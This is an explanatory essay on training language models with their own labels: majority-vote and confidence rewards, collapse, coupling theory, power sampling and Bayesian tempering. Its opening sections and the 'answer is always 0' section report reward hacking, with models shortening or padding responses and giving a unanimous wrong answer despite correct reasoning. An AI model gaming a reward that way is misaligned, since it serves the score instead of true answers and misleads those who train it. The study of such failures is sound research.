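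Five rewards failed in three ways. With two of them, majority voting and self-certainty, accuracy declined slowly. With another, the probability reward, responses became very short because each extra token multiplies the probability by a number below 1. A 100-token response with a probability of 0.9 per token takes about 15 bits to encode, while a ten-token response at 0.7 per token takes about five. The short response therefore gets roughly 1,000 times the reward, even though the model is less confident about each token.

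Rewarding either low entropy or average log probability led to repetition. If a 100-token response takes 50 bits, it averages 0.5 bits per token. Adding 400 repeated tokens at 0.01 bits each raises the total to 54 bits but lowers the average to about 0.11, so scoring by the average rewards padding that an ordinary code length would penalise.

To see what happens to individual questions, He and colleagues trained the model separately on each of 25 problems, using average log probability. The model's preferred answer switched between right and wrong in only three cases. In the other 22, the model became more confident in the answer it already preferred.

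Yet training on one problem can help with another. In one experiment, a model was trained separately on each of six problems for which the highest-reward response was mostly wrong. Its answers to two problems still went from wrong to right when it trained on a different problem. The model also learned to answer only these two correctly when it trained on them directly, so they may have been unusually easy to correct.

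### Small training sets stay stable

Whether training collapsed depended on the number of problems. He and colleagues ran 600 steps of majority voting on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems, with 32 problems per step. Training stayed stable on sets of 32 and 128 but collapsed on sets of 512 or more. When they repeated the runs on 32 and 512 problems with three random seeds each, none of the runs on 32 collapsed and all of the runs on 512 did. Repetition can't have caused the collapse, because the model saw each problem 600 times in the smallest set and only about once in the largest.

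They suggest that a small set of problems leads the model to memorise particular answers without changing its general behaviour. After 600 steps on 32 problems, the KL divergence from the original model was only 0.057, and with 512 problems it was about twice that. This fits their explanation, but the change could also be smaller because the model avoided collapse.

Small question sets suit test-time training, in which the model trains on the questions it has to answer. Training on majority votes for 40 competition problems improved accuracy on those problems and on a separate competition, and the training did not collapse.

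Training on majority answers could improve a model even when those answers were wrong. He and colleagues selected 32 problems on which the original model's majority answer was wrong. After 100 steps, none of the majority answers in training was correct, but accuracy on two other sets of competition problems had improved. These gains can't have come from correct labels. The model may have learned the form of the answer, as with randomly labelled examples in a prompt. He and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes early gains to this.

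They also used the collapse to predict how much a model would gain from training on correct answers. Among the seven models they tested, those that went through more steps of majority voting before collapsing gained more. The test used less than a fifth as many tokens as training on correct answers, and it predicted the gains better than a common measure that compares a model's accuracy with one attempt and with 256.

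He and colleagues say the test requires no labels, but they define collapse as the step at which fewer than 1% of the majority rewards agree with the correct ones, and finding that step requires an answer key. In the fast version of the test, three models collapsed after 14–22 steps and four after 112–195, so the correlation may mostly reflect the difference between these two groups.

### The answer is always 0

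In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained the model Qwen2.5-3B with majority votes on science questions. Accuracy improved at first, then collapsed after about 500 steps.

At step 846, the model still reasoned sensibly. Asked how much sugar to dissolve in 100 grams of water for a given concentration, it correctly calculated 68.4 grams but gave 0 as its final answer. On a question about a wheel slowed by friction, it derived the right formula for the maximum speed and again answered 0. Because all the responses to each question agreed on 0, they all received the full reward.

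Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Co-rewarding*, found the same thing in a maths problem. After majority-vote training, a model correctly worked out that 109 + 33 = 142, but then gave 0 as its answer.

The majority reward doesn't favour answering 0 to every question over other unanimous answers, even though no set of answers is easier to compress. If a model answers 1,000 questions with 99% confidence in each answer, a code based on its own probabilities needs 14.5 bits for the whole labelling, whether the answers are all different and correct or all 0. The rewards are equal too, because each question has its own vote. Something else in the training process must therefore push the model towards giving the same answer to every question.

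### How questions influence one another

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, proposes that the push comes from parameters that affect every question. In Ding's model, each of N questions has two possible answers, and the natural log of the odds for the first answer to question i is

zᵢ = uᵢ + λv.

Each question has its own number uᵢ, all questions share v, and λ is the coupling strength. In a language model, v could represent a habit such as preferring a particular number.

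With three responses per question, a majority-vote update moves the log odds on average in proportion to

F = p(1−p)(2p−1),

where p is the probability of the first answer. F is positive when p is above 1/2 and negative when it is below, so each question moves towards its current majority. The push is strongest, at 0.096, when the majority answer has a probability of 79%.

Each question supplies 1/N of the training signal. Its own parameter receives only that share, but v collects the signals from all the questions. The total change is therefore proportional to

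F(zᵢ)/N + λ² × (average of F over all questions).

If half of the questions favour each answer, the average is zero and v doesn't change. Suppose random sampling shifts all the questions slightly towards the first answer. As long as majorities are below 79%, the questions that already favoured the first answer contribute more to the average and the others contribute less, so the average becomes positive and the shift grows. Above 79%, the effect reverses and the shift shrinks.

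The outcome depends on whether the questions become confident before the shift gets too large. With more questions, each one takes longer to become confident, but the shift grows at the same rate. By the time the majorities reach 79%, the shift has grown by a factor of about

(F*/F₀)^(λ²N),

where F₀ is the strength of the push at the start and F* is its maximum. Suppose λ is 0.1 and each majority starts at 62%. The factor is then 1.7 for 100 questions and about 170 for 1,000. Collapse becomes likely at around

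N = ln(1/δ) / (λ² × ln(F*/F₀)),

where δ is the size of the random shift that starts the process.

In Ding's simulations with these settings, the threshold was 536 questions. Accuracy stayed near the initial 80% below the threshold, but above it every question ended up with the same answer and accuracy fell to 50%, while the reward approached its maximum. Making the coupling eight times weaker raised the threshold from 60 questions to 5,750. Raising the initial majorities from 54% to 75% raised it from 189 to 8,740, and no run collapsed when the majorities started above 79%.

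Coupling can also prevent collapse. If becoming more confident on one question makes the model more confident in its existing answers to others, its answers to all the questions sharpen faster. When this effect is strong enough, collapse doesn't occur in Ding's model, however many questions there are.

Ding then trained a small neural network to predict whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. One version ran the network on the digits in both orders and subtracted the results, which cancels any shift common to all inputs. This version never collapsed. Adding a shared shift back made it collapse, and almost every run collapsed once the coupling was strong. An ordinary network collapsed more often when there were more problems and when the starting model was less confident. These results are good evidence that a shared direction can cause collapse.

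Predicting a collapse in advance was harder. Forecasts based on the initial network were on the right side of 50% in 71% of cases, no better than always predicting collapse. One network that was safe according to the theory collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. Ding didn't test pretrained language models, and nobody has measured λ in one, so the theory can't yet explain why the threshold in He and colleagues' experiments lay between 128 and 512. It also doesn't explain why training in two separate studies ended with the answer 0, though perhaps 0 was a common answer to begin with.

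More data also fail to help in the Grünwald-Langford problem, but for a different reason. The labels in that problem come from outside, and MDL's criterion scores a bad classifier above the good one. The majority reward, by contrast, gives "0 every time" no higher a score than a unanimous set of correct answers. More questions do harm in Ding's model because they give a random shift more time to grow. Chance also decides between two equally wrong hypotheses about a coin, but the tosses are evidence about the coin, while an extra unlabeled question provides no evidence about its answer.

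### Labels from a rephrased question or a slower model

If collapse happens because the labels come from the model's own latest answers, taking them from elsewhere should help. Zhang and colleagues tried two ways of doing this. The first uses the majority answer to a rephrased question as the label for the original, and vice versa. The second uses the majority answer from a teacher, which is a slowly updated copy of the model. At each step, the teacher moves 1% of the way towards the current model early in training and 0.01% near the end.

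The table gives accuracy for Qwen3-4B-Base after training on about 14,000 maths problems. MATH500 and GSM8K are general maths benchmarks, and the other two consist of competition problems.

| Source of labels | MATH500 | GSM8K | AMC | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.2% | 26.2% | 21.1% | 4.6% |
| Own majority vote | 73.4% | 64.1% | 40.8% | 9.2% |
| Rephrased question | 73.8% | 75.9% | 43.8% | 10.6% |
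| Slow teacher | 77.8% | 91.9% | 48.5% | 14.3% |
| Correct answers | 83.6% | 85.1% | 52.9% | 20.6% |

The slow teacher did better than the model's own votes on all four benchmarks. It also beat correct answers on GSM8K, but correct answers were clearly better on the other three. GSM8K is easier than MATH500, so the model's low starting score on GSM8K probably reflects trouble with the format more than a lack of ability.

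Rephrasing prevented a collapse on one training set but not on the larger one in the table. The method also had outside help, because a model with 32 billion parameters rephrased the questions. A wrong answer that doesn't depend on the wording, such as 0, would still pass the check.

Training with the slow teacher remained stable on both sets. If the model suddenly starts answering 0, it earns no reward for doing so until the teacher gives that answer too. In terms of code length, the code changes too slowly for the model to give a new answer a short code at once. Freezing the teacher would stop the code from changing at all, but Zhang and colleagues found that the teacher's labels then stopped improving and the final model was usually less accurate. Their runs lasted about 300 steps, or fewer than three passes through the larger set. The most stable runs by He and colleagues collapsed after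 about four passes, so the slow teacher may only delay collapse.

Ding tested a bonus for keeping the model's answers balanced across questions. In the simulations, a large enough bonus prevented collapse and preserved accuracy. In the neural network experiment, the bonus stopped the network from giving the same answer to every question, but accuracy still fell to chance. The network's answers followed a balanced pattern unrelated to the task.

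Preparation before reinforcement learning can also help. In Rahman and colleagues' experiments, majority voting worked only for models with extra training in maths, while self-certainty led to collapse in every setting. A small Llama model that had failed with majority votes improved when the researchers first fine-tuned it on worked solutions that included the reasoning, but not when they used the final solutions alone. More pretraining on maths text increased the benefit of the worked solutions. They kept only solutions with correct final answers, so this preparation relied on an answer key.

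### Checking answers outside the model

He et al. recommend rewards that don't depend on the model's confidence. For example, a program can run code against tests or check a formal proof. A model that answered 0 to every question would fail nearly every check, however confident it became.

Their own experiment used a weaker check. The task was Countdown, in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. A program could easily have checked the solutions, but the model judged them itself, using a separate prompt. This worked much better than rewarding average log probability. The judgments became less accurate around step 200, as the model began to exploit them, but their accuracy then recovered while true performance kept rising.

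The result shows that a model's check of its own solution can be a better training signal than its confidence in that solution. However, Qwen3-1.7B-Base succeeded with only one of two prompts for judging. A version already trained to follow instructions succeeded with both, and its accuracy rose from just over 60% to more than 80%. Arithmetic is also unusually easy to check. When a model can't detect its own mistakes, training it on its own judgements may reward the same errors as training it on majority votes.

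## Whether tempering can correct a model that writes its own labels

Tempering can correct a learner only if outside evidence shows which exponent to use. In regression and classification, each new observation provides that evidence. When a model writes its own labels, they match its beliefs whether or not those beliefs are right, so they can't show that the exponent needs to change.

### Three exponents

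Three settings can look like the same correction:

learning rate: P_η(H|D) ∝ P(D|H)^η × P(H)

inverse temperature: p_β(y) ∝ p(y)^β

penalty weight: π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/τ)

Raising η gives the observed data D more influence on the choice of hypothesis, relative to the prior. Raising β moves probability to the answers y that the model already finds likely, while lowering it makes all answers more equally likely. The last formula gives the ideal result of training with a reward r and a KL penalty towards the starting model π₀. Raising τ keeps the model closer to π₀ and reduces the influence of the reward.

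The effect of τ depends on the reward. If r is the log likelihood of real data under each hypothesis, the last formula becomes Bayes' rule with η = 1/τ. If r is the starting model's own log probability, the result is p^β with β = 1 + 1/τ, so τ = 1/3 gives β = 4.

Many label-free rewards use the current model's probabilities instead. Suppose the reward is the current model's log probability, while the penalty still applies to changes from the starting model. Each update then changes the exponent from b to 1 + b/τ. With τ = 2, the exponent goes from 1 to 1.5 to 1.75 and approaches 2. With τ = 1, it grows by 1 at every update, without limit. A heavy enough penalty can therefore stop the sharpening, but it also preserves the starting model's mistakes. Mixing in the initial context, as Qiu and colleagues did, similarly pulls answers back towards the starting model.

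Lowering η works in the Grünwald-Langford problem because the prior gives the good classifier a short description. In self-training, the prior is the pretrained model. If that model gives a false answer a probability of 70% and the true one 30%, returning to the prior restores that split. Setting β to 1/2 changes it to about 60–40, and no positive β makes the true answer more likely than the false one.

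Qiu and colleagues define a prior proportional to 2^(β × coherence). When Bayes' rule combines this prior with labels, β also controls how much weight the labels get relative to coherence. Doubling β therefore ranks the labellings exactly as halving η would.

### Power sampling

SafeBayes usually makes a learner less certain. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, did the opposite by raising β. Their method, power sampling, leaves the model unchanged and samples whole responses with probability proportional to p^β.

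Ordinary low-temperature sampling raises each next-token probability to a power, regardless of how the response might continue. In the earlier model, 60% of responses begin with "A" and split evenly among ten continuations, while 40% begin with "B" and all continue the same way. At β = 4, low-temperature sampling begins with "A" 84% of the time, but power sampling produces the "B" response 99.5% of the time.

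Karan and Du's sampler picks a random position in a response, rewrites everything after it, and then decides whether to keep the new version. If the base model does the rewriting at its normal temperature, the chance of keeping it is

min(1, [p(new)/p(old)]^(β−1)).

At β = 4, a new version half as likely as the old one has a one-in-eight chance of replacing it. Karan and Du sampled their rewrites at a lower temperature, which requires a slightly different formula for that chance. With ten rewrites per 192-token block, their method generated about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

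They compared it with reinforcement learning on maths problems with correct answers. HumanEval tests programming and GPQA tests science.

| Model and benchmark | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA | 27.8% | 35.3% | 38.9% | 39.9% |
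| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |

Low temperature alone accounts for most of the improvement, including 19 of the 25 percentage points that the Qwen model gained on MATH500. The comparison on Phi also makes power sampling look better, because reinforcement learning made that model worse at programming. Still, power sampling required no training and came close to reinforcement learning on the Qwen model. Its responses also stayed varied. With many attempts at each MATH500 problem, it solved about as many problems as the base model did, while the model trained by reinforcement learning solved fewer.

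A 2026 follow-up with the same main title, *Reasoning with Sampling*, keeps the target distribution but starts rewriting where the next token is most uncertain. It reports better results.

These gains suggest that the base models were too uncertain, like the image networks that predicted better with an exponent above 1. But a higher exponent can also favour a wrong answer. In the earlier example, a wrong answer had one wording with probability 10%, and the right answer had 100 wordings with probability 0.5% each. Ordinary sampling favours the right answer by five to one, but sampling at β = 2 favours the wrong answer by four to one.

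Karan and Du acknowledge that the most likely response isn't necessarily the best. They found that accuracy on MATH500 was highest at β = 4 and changed little above β = 2. The sampler needs no labels, but they used the benchmark's answer key to compare values of β.

### Labels that always fit the model

The following argument is an inference from the theory, not a published theorem. Suppose a Bayesian learner draws an observation from its own predictions, updates on it as if it were real, and then draws the next. The whole sequence then follows the Bayesian mixture, which is the same distribution that results from sampling one hypothesis from the prior and generating all the data from it. The data therefore look as though one of the learner's hypotheses is true, even if none of them is.

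If the class contains only the 20% and 80% coins and the real coin is fair, encoding real tosses takes an average of 1.32 bits each under either hypothesis. If either hypothesis were true, the average would be only 0.72 bits. After 1,000 tosses, the total is about 600 bits higher than expected under either hypothesis, which is clear evidence that both are wrong.

When the learner generates the tosses itself, the first is heads half of the time. After a head, the learner gives the 80% coin a probability of 0.8, so the next toss is heads with probability 0.68. The learner soon becomes nearly certain of one coin and generates tosses at that coin's rate. The average code length then falls to 0.72 bits per toss, as the hypothesis predicts.

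SafeBayes scores each observation before the learner updates on it, and here those scores would not lead it to lower η. On the second generated toss, the average score is 1.11 bits at η = 1 and a worse 1.20 bits at η = 1/2. The lower rate does not score better on average on any later toss. If the grid included values above 1, they would score better than η = 1.

SafeBayes couldn't choose η from real tosses of a fair coin either, so the running classification example shows more clearly what the learner loses. Suppose the learner has settled on a bad classifier with no training errors and an assumed noise rate of 1%. The table compares this classifier with the good one on new examples.

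| Classifier | Bits per real label | Bits per label generated by the bad classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.72 | 1.09 |
| Bad | 2.00 | 0.08 |

With real labels, SafeBayes would choose a lower η, at which the good classifier wins. But the bad classifier scores far better on the model's own labels, and adding more of them only reinforces the mistake.

*Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2026) reviews a theorem by Doob that supports part of this argument. The theorem shows that a Bayesian learner's beliefs converge with probability 1 if the data follow the learner's own predictive distribution. Esponda and Pouzo point out that it does not apply when the model is wrong, because real data then follow some other distribution. Data that the learner generated do meet the condition, so its beliefs converge, but where they converge depends on the prior and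 chance.

Grünwald and van Ommen loosely describe SafeBayes as a "prior predictive check", which compares real data with what the model and prior predict. SafeBayes chooses an η far below 1 only if the standard posterior fails to concentrate, which is unlikely when the model and prior generate the data.

Training on sampled labels doesn't change accuracy on average either. In the coin example, the probability of heads moves from 0.5 to 0.68 or 0.32 with equal chances, so its average is still 0.5. A Bayesian model that gives the right answer a probability of 70% will still give it 70% on average after training on its own samples, even if every run ends with the model nearly certain of one answer.

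### How language models differ from this Bayesian learner

In practice, the questions usually come from outside the model even when the labels don't. If the model also assigns probabilities to questions, encoding them may take more bits than expected, which would be evidence that the model is wrong. But this wouldn't show which answers are wrong, and the naive Bayes classifier in the baby example fitted its inputs perfectly while labelling some of them badly.

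Many methods also select labels by majority vote instead of sampling them. If a model gives one answer a probability of 70%, a sampled label takes 0.88 bits to encode on average, but the majority of many samples is almost always that answer, which takes only 0.51 bits. The labels are then easier to predict than the model's probabilities imply, so a check based on code length would favour a higher exponent, as if the model were too uncertain, even if the majority is wrong.

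Language models also follow Bayes' rule only roughly. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tested whether a model's average prediction stays the same after the model reads its own samples, as Bayes' rule requires. Llama 2, Mistral and several GPT models were given 50 coin tosses and had to continue the sequence. Most models passed the test when they generated 25 more tosses, with GPT-4 the main exception, but failures were more common with 100. All the models except GPT-3.5 clearly failed on one set of normally distributed numbers, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed on a made-up medical task.

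Falck and colleagues call these shifts "introspective hallucinations" because the model changes its prediction without any new information. They also note that small errors add up over long sequences. For example, if the chance of an error is 1% at each step, the chance of at least one error is 22% over 25 steps and 63% over 100.

*LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* (Chlon, Khamis and colleagues, 2025) measured how much such departures lengthen the code. After 256 yes-or-no observations, Qwen2.5-7B needed 0.020 more bits per prediction than exact Bayesian inference, and the 14-billion-parameter version needed 0.011 more. The gap was larger when the 7-billion-parameter model continued pairs of numbers from a linear regression, at 0.39 bits after 25 examples and 0.13 after 100. The Bayesian description is therefore a good approximation on simple tasks with plenty of examples,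 but it may be poor over a long training run.

The drift may be brief on ordinary questions. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly with its earlier answers in the prompt. Its average probabilities shifted over about the first five answers and then stabilised. Starting with five independently sampled answers in the prompt greatly reduced the shift.

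Drift could show that a model is inconsistent, but a consistent model can still be wrong. Kim and colleagues reduced the drift further by fine-tuning and report that this didn't lower accuracy. Reducing drift is useful for measuring uncertainty, but it doesn't give the model a way to detect false answers.

### Learners whose actions shape their data

Economists have studied a milder problem, in which the outcomes are real but depend on what the learner does. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, define an equilibrium in which the learner's action is the best one given its belief, and its belief is the closest available, in KL divergence, to the outcomes of that action. They prove that if behaviour converges, it converges to such an equilibrium.

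In one example, an instructor watches a student perform, then praises or criticises the student and watches a second performance. The two performances are independent, so a better one tends to follow a bad one whatever the instructor says. The instructor wrongly believes the comment causes the change.

Suppose performances have a standard deviation of 1, and an instructor who criticises an above-average performance incurs a penalty of twice its distance above the average. An honest instructor, who praises above-average performances and criticises the rest, would see an average gain of 0.80 after criticism and an average loss of 0.80 after praise. Criticism therefore seems to be worth 1.60 more than praise, enough to outweigh the penalty for performances up to 0.80 above average. The instructor starts to praise only the best performances, which makes the average drop after praise larger. The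 process settles when the instructor criticises 81% of performances and believes that criticism is worth 1.77 more than praise. By then the instructor has seen many outcomes of both actions, and they fit the false belief more closely than earlier outcomes did.

Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2020), in *Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning*, showed that behaviour can settle on an action only if the action is best under every belief that ties for the best fit to its outcomes. Otherwise, the learner's beliefs may move to one that favours a different action. If the learner thinks its actions don't affect the outcomes, every equilibrium that meets a stricter version of this condition has some chance of being the final result, whatever the initial beliefs. Training a model on its own labels as if they came from outside involves a similar mistake. If the result carries over, a good starting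 model would not rule out a bad outcome.

Simplicity can also decide between beliefs that fit equally well. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (Jin, 2026) gives the example of a worker whose poor results could mean either that she has no ability or that her circumstances exactly cancel the ability she has. Cancellation requires two quantities to take exact values, while having no ability requires only one. Her beliefs therefore concentrate on having no ability, even if cancellation is the truth. In one version, she discovers the truth whenever she tries another job, but blames herself again when she returns to the old one. Jin also applies the theory to agents who act on the predictions of neural networks, including language models.

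A model rewarded for agreeing with itself is in a worse position than the instructor and the worker, because they at least observe real outcomes, while its training may include none.

### Choosing the exponent with trusted answers

A working equivalent of SafeBayes needs some observations that the model did not write. A trainer could set aside a few trusted answers and use them to choose β, the penalty weight τ or the time to stop training. As in SafeBayes, the trainer could test the model on each new batch of trusted answers before adding the batch to the training data, so that every answer helps both to choose these settings and to train the model.

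The scoring method also matters. Suppose that for every yes-or-no question, a model assigns 70% probability to one of the two answers. The table shows what happens if it draws one answer per question at different values of β.

| β | Accuracy if the preferred answer is right 70% of the time | Log loss in the same case, bits | Accuracy if the preferred answer is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
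| 1/2 | 54% | 0.91 | 48% |
| 1 | 58% | 0.88 | 46% |
| 2 | 64% | 0.98 | 43% |
| 4 | 69% | 1.51 | 41% |

If the preferred answer is right 70% of the time, the model's stated confidence is accurate and log loss is lowest at β = 1. For someone who only wants correct answers, β = 4 would work better. The trainer should therefore score each β by a measure that fits the model's purpose. Grünwald and van Ommen's regression experiments support this advice, since cross-validation chose a good learning rate when scoring by squared error and a terrible one when scoring by the mixture's log loss.

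If the preferred answer is right only 40% of the time, checking it against trusted answers would show that sharpening does harm. But lowering β can't raise accuracy above 50%, the level of a coin toss. To do better, the model needs new evidence from which to learn different answers.

With a hundred trusted answers, a trainer can measure an accuracy of 70% to within about nine percentage points. This is enough to notice when a model starts giving the same answer to every question, but not to choose between exponents whose accuracies differ by three points. Two thousand answers would reduce the margin to about two points. A trainer who compares many settings on the same answers needs separate answers to measure the best setting's accuracy, because its winning score is partly luck.

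The choice of questions in the trusted set may matter more than their number, because the set has to include cases where the likely wrong rule and the right one give different answers. A model that answers 0 to everything will fail on almost any trusted set, but a model that labels solutions by whether a professor agrees with them will pass if the professor is right about every trusted example.

Outside checks can replace some of the trusted answers. Besides tests for code, He and colleagues describe methods that reward a model for predicting existing text. In one, the model reasons before predicting the next token, and its reward depends on how much the reasoning improves the prediction. The model didn't write the text, so its predictions can be wrong. But the text also contains people's mistakes, so better predictions don't always mean truer answers.
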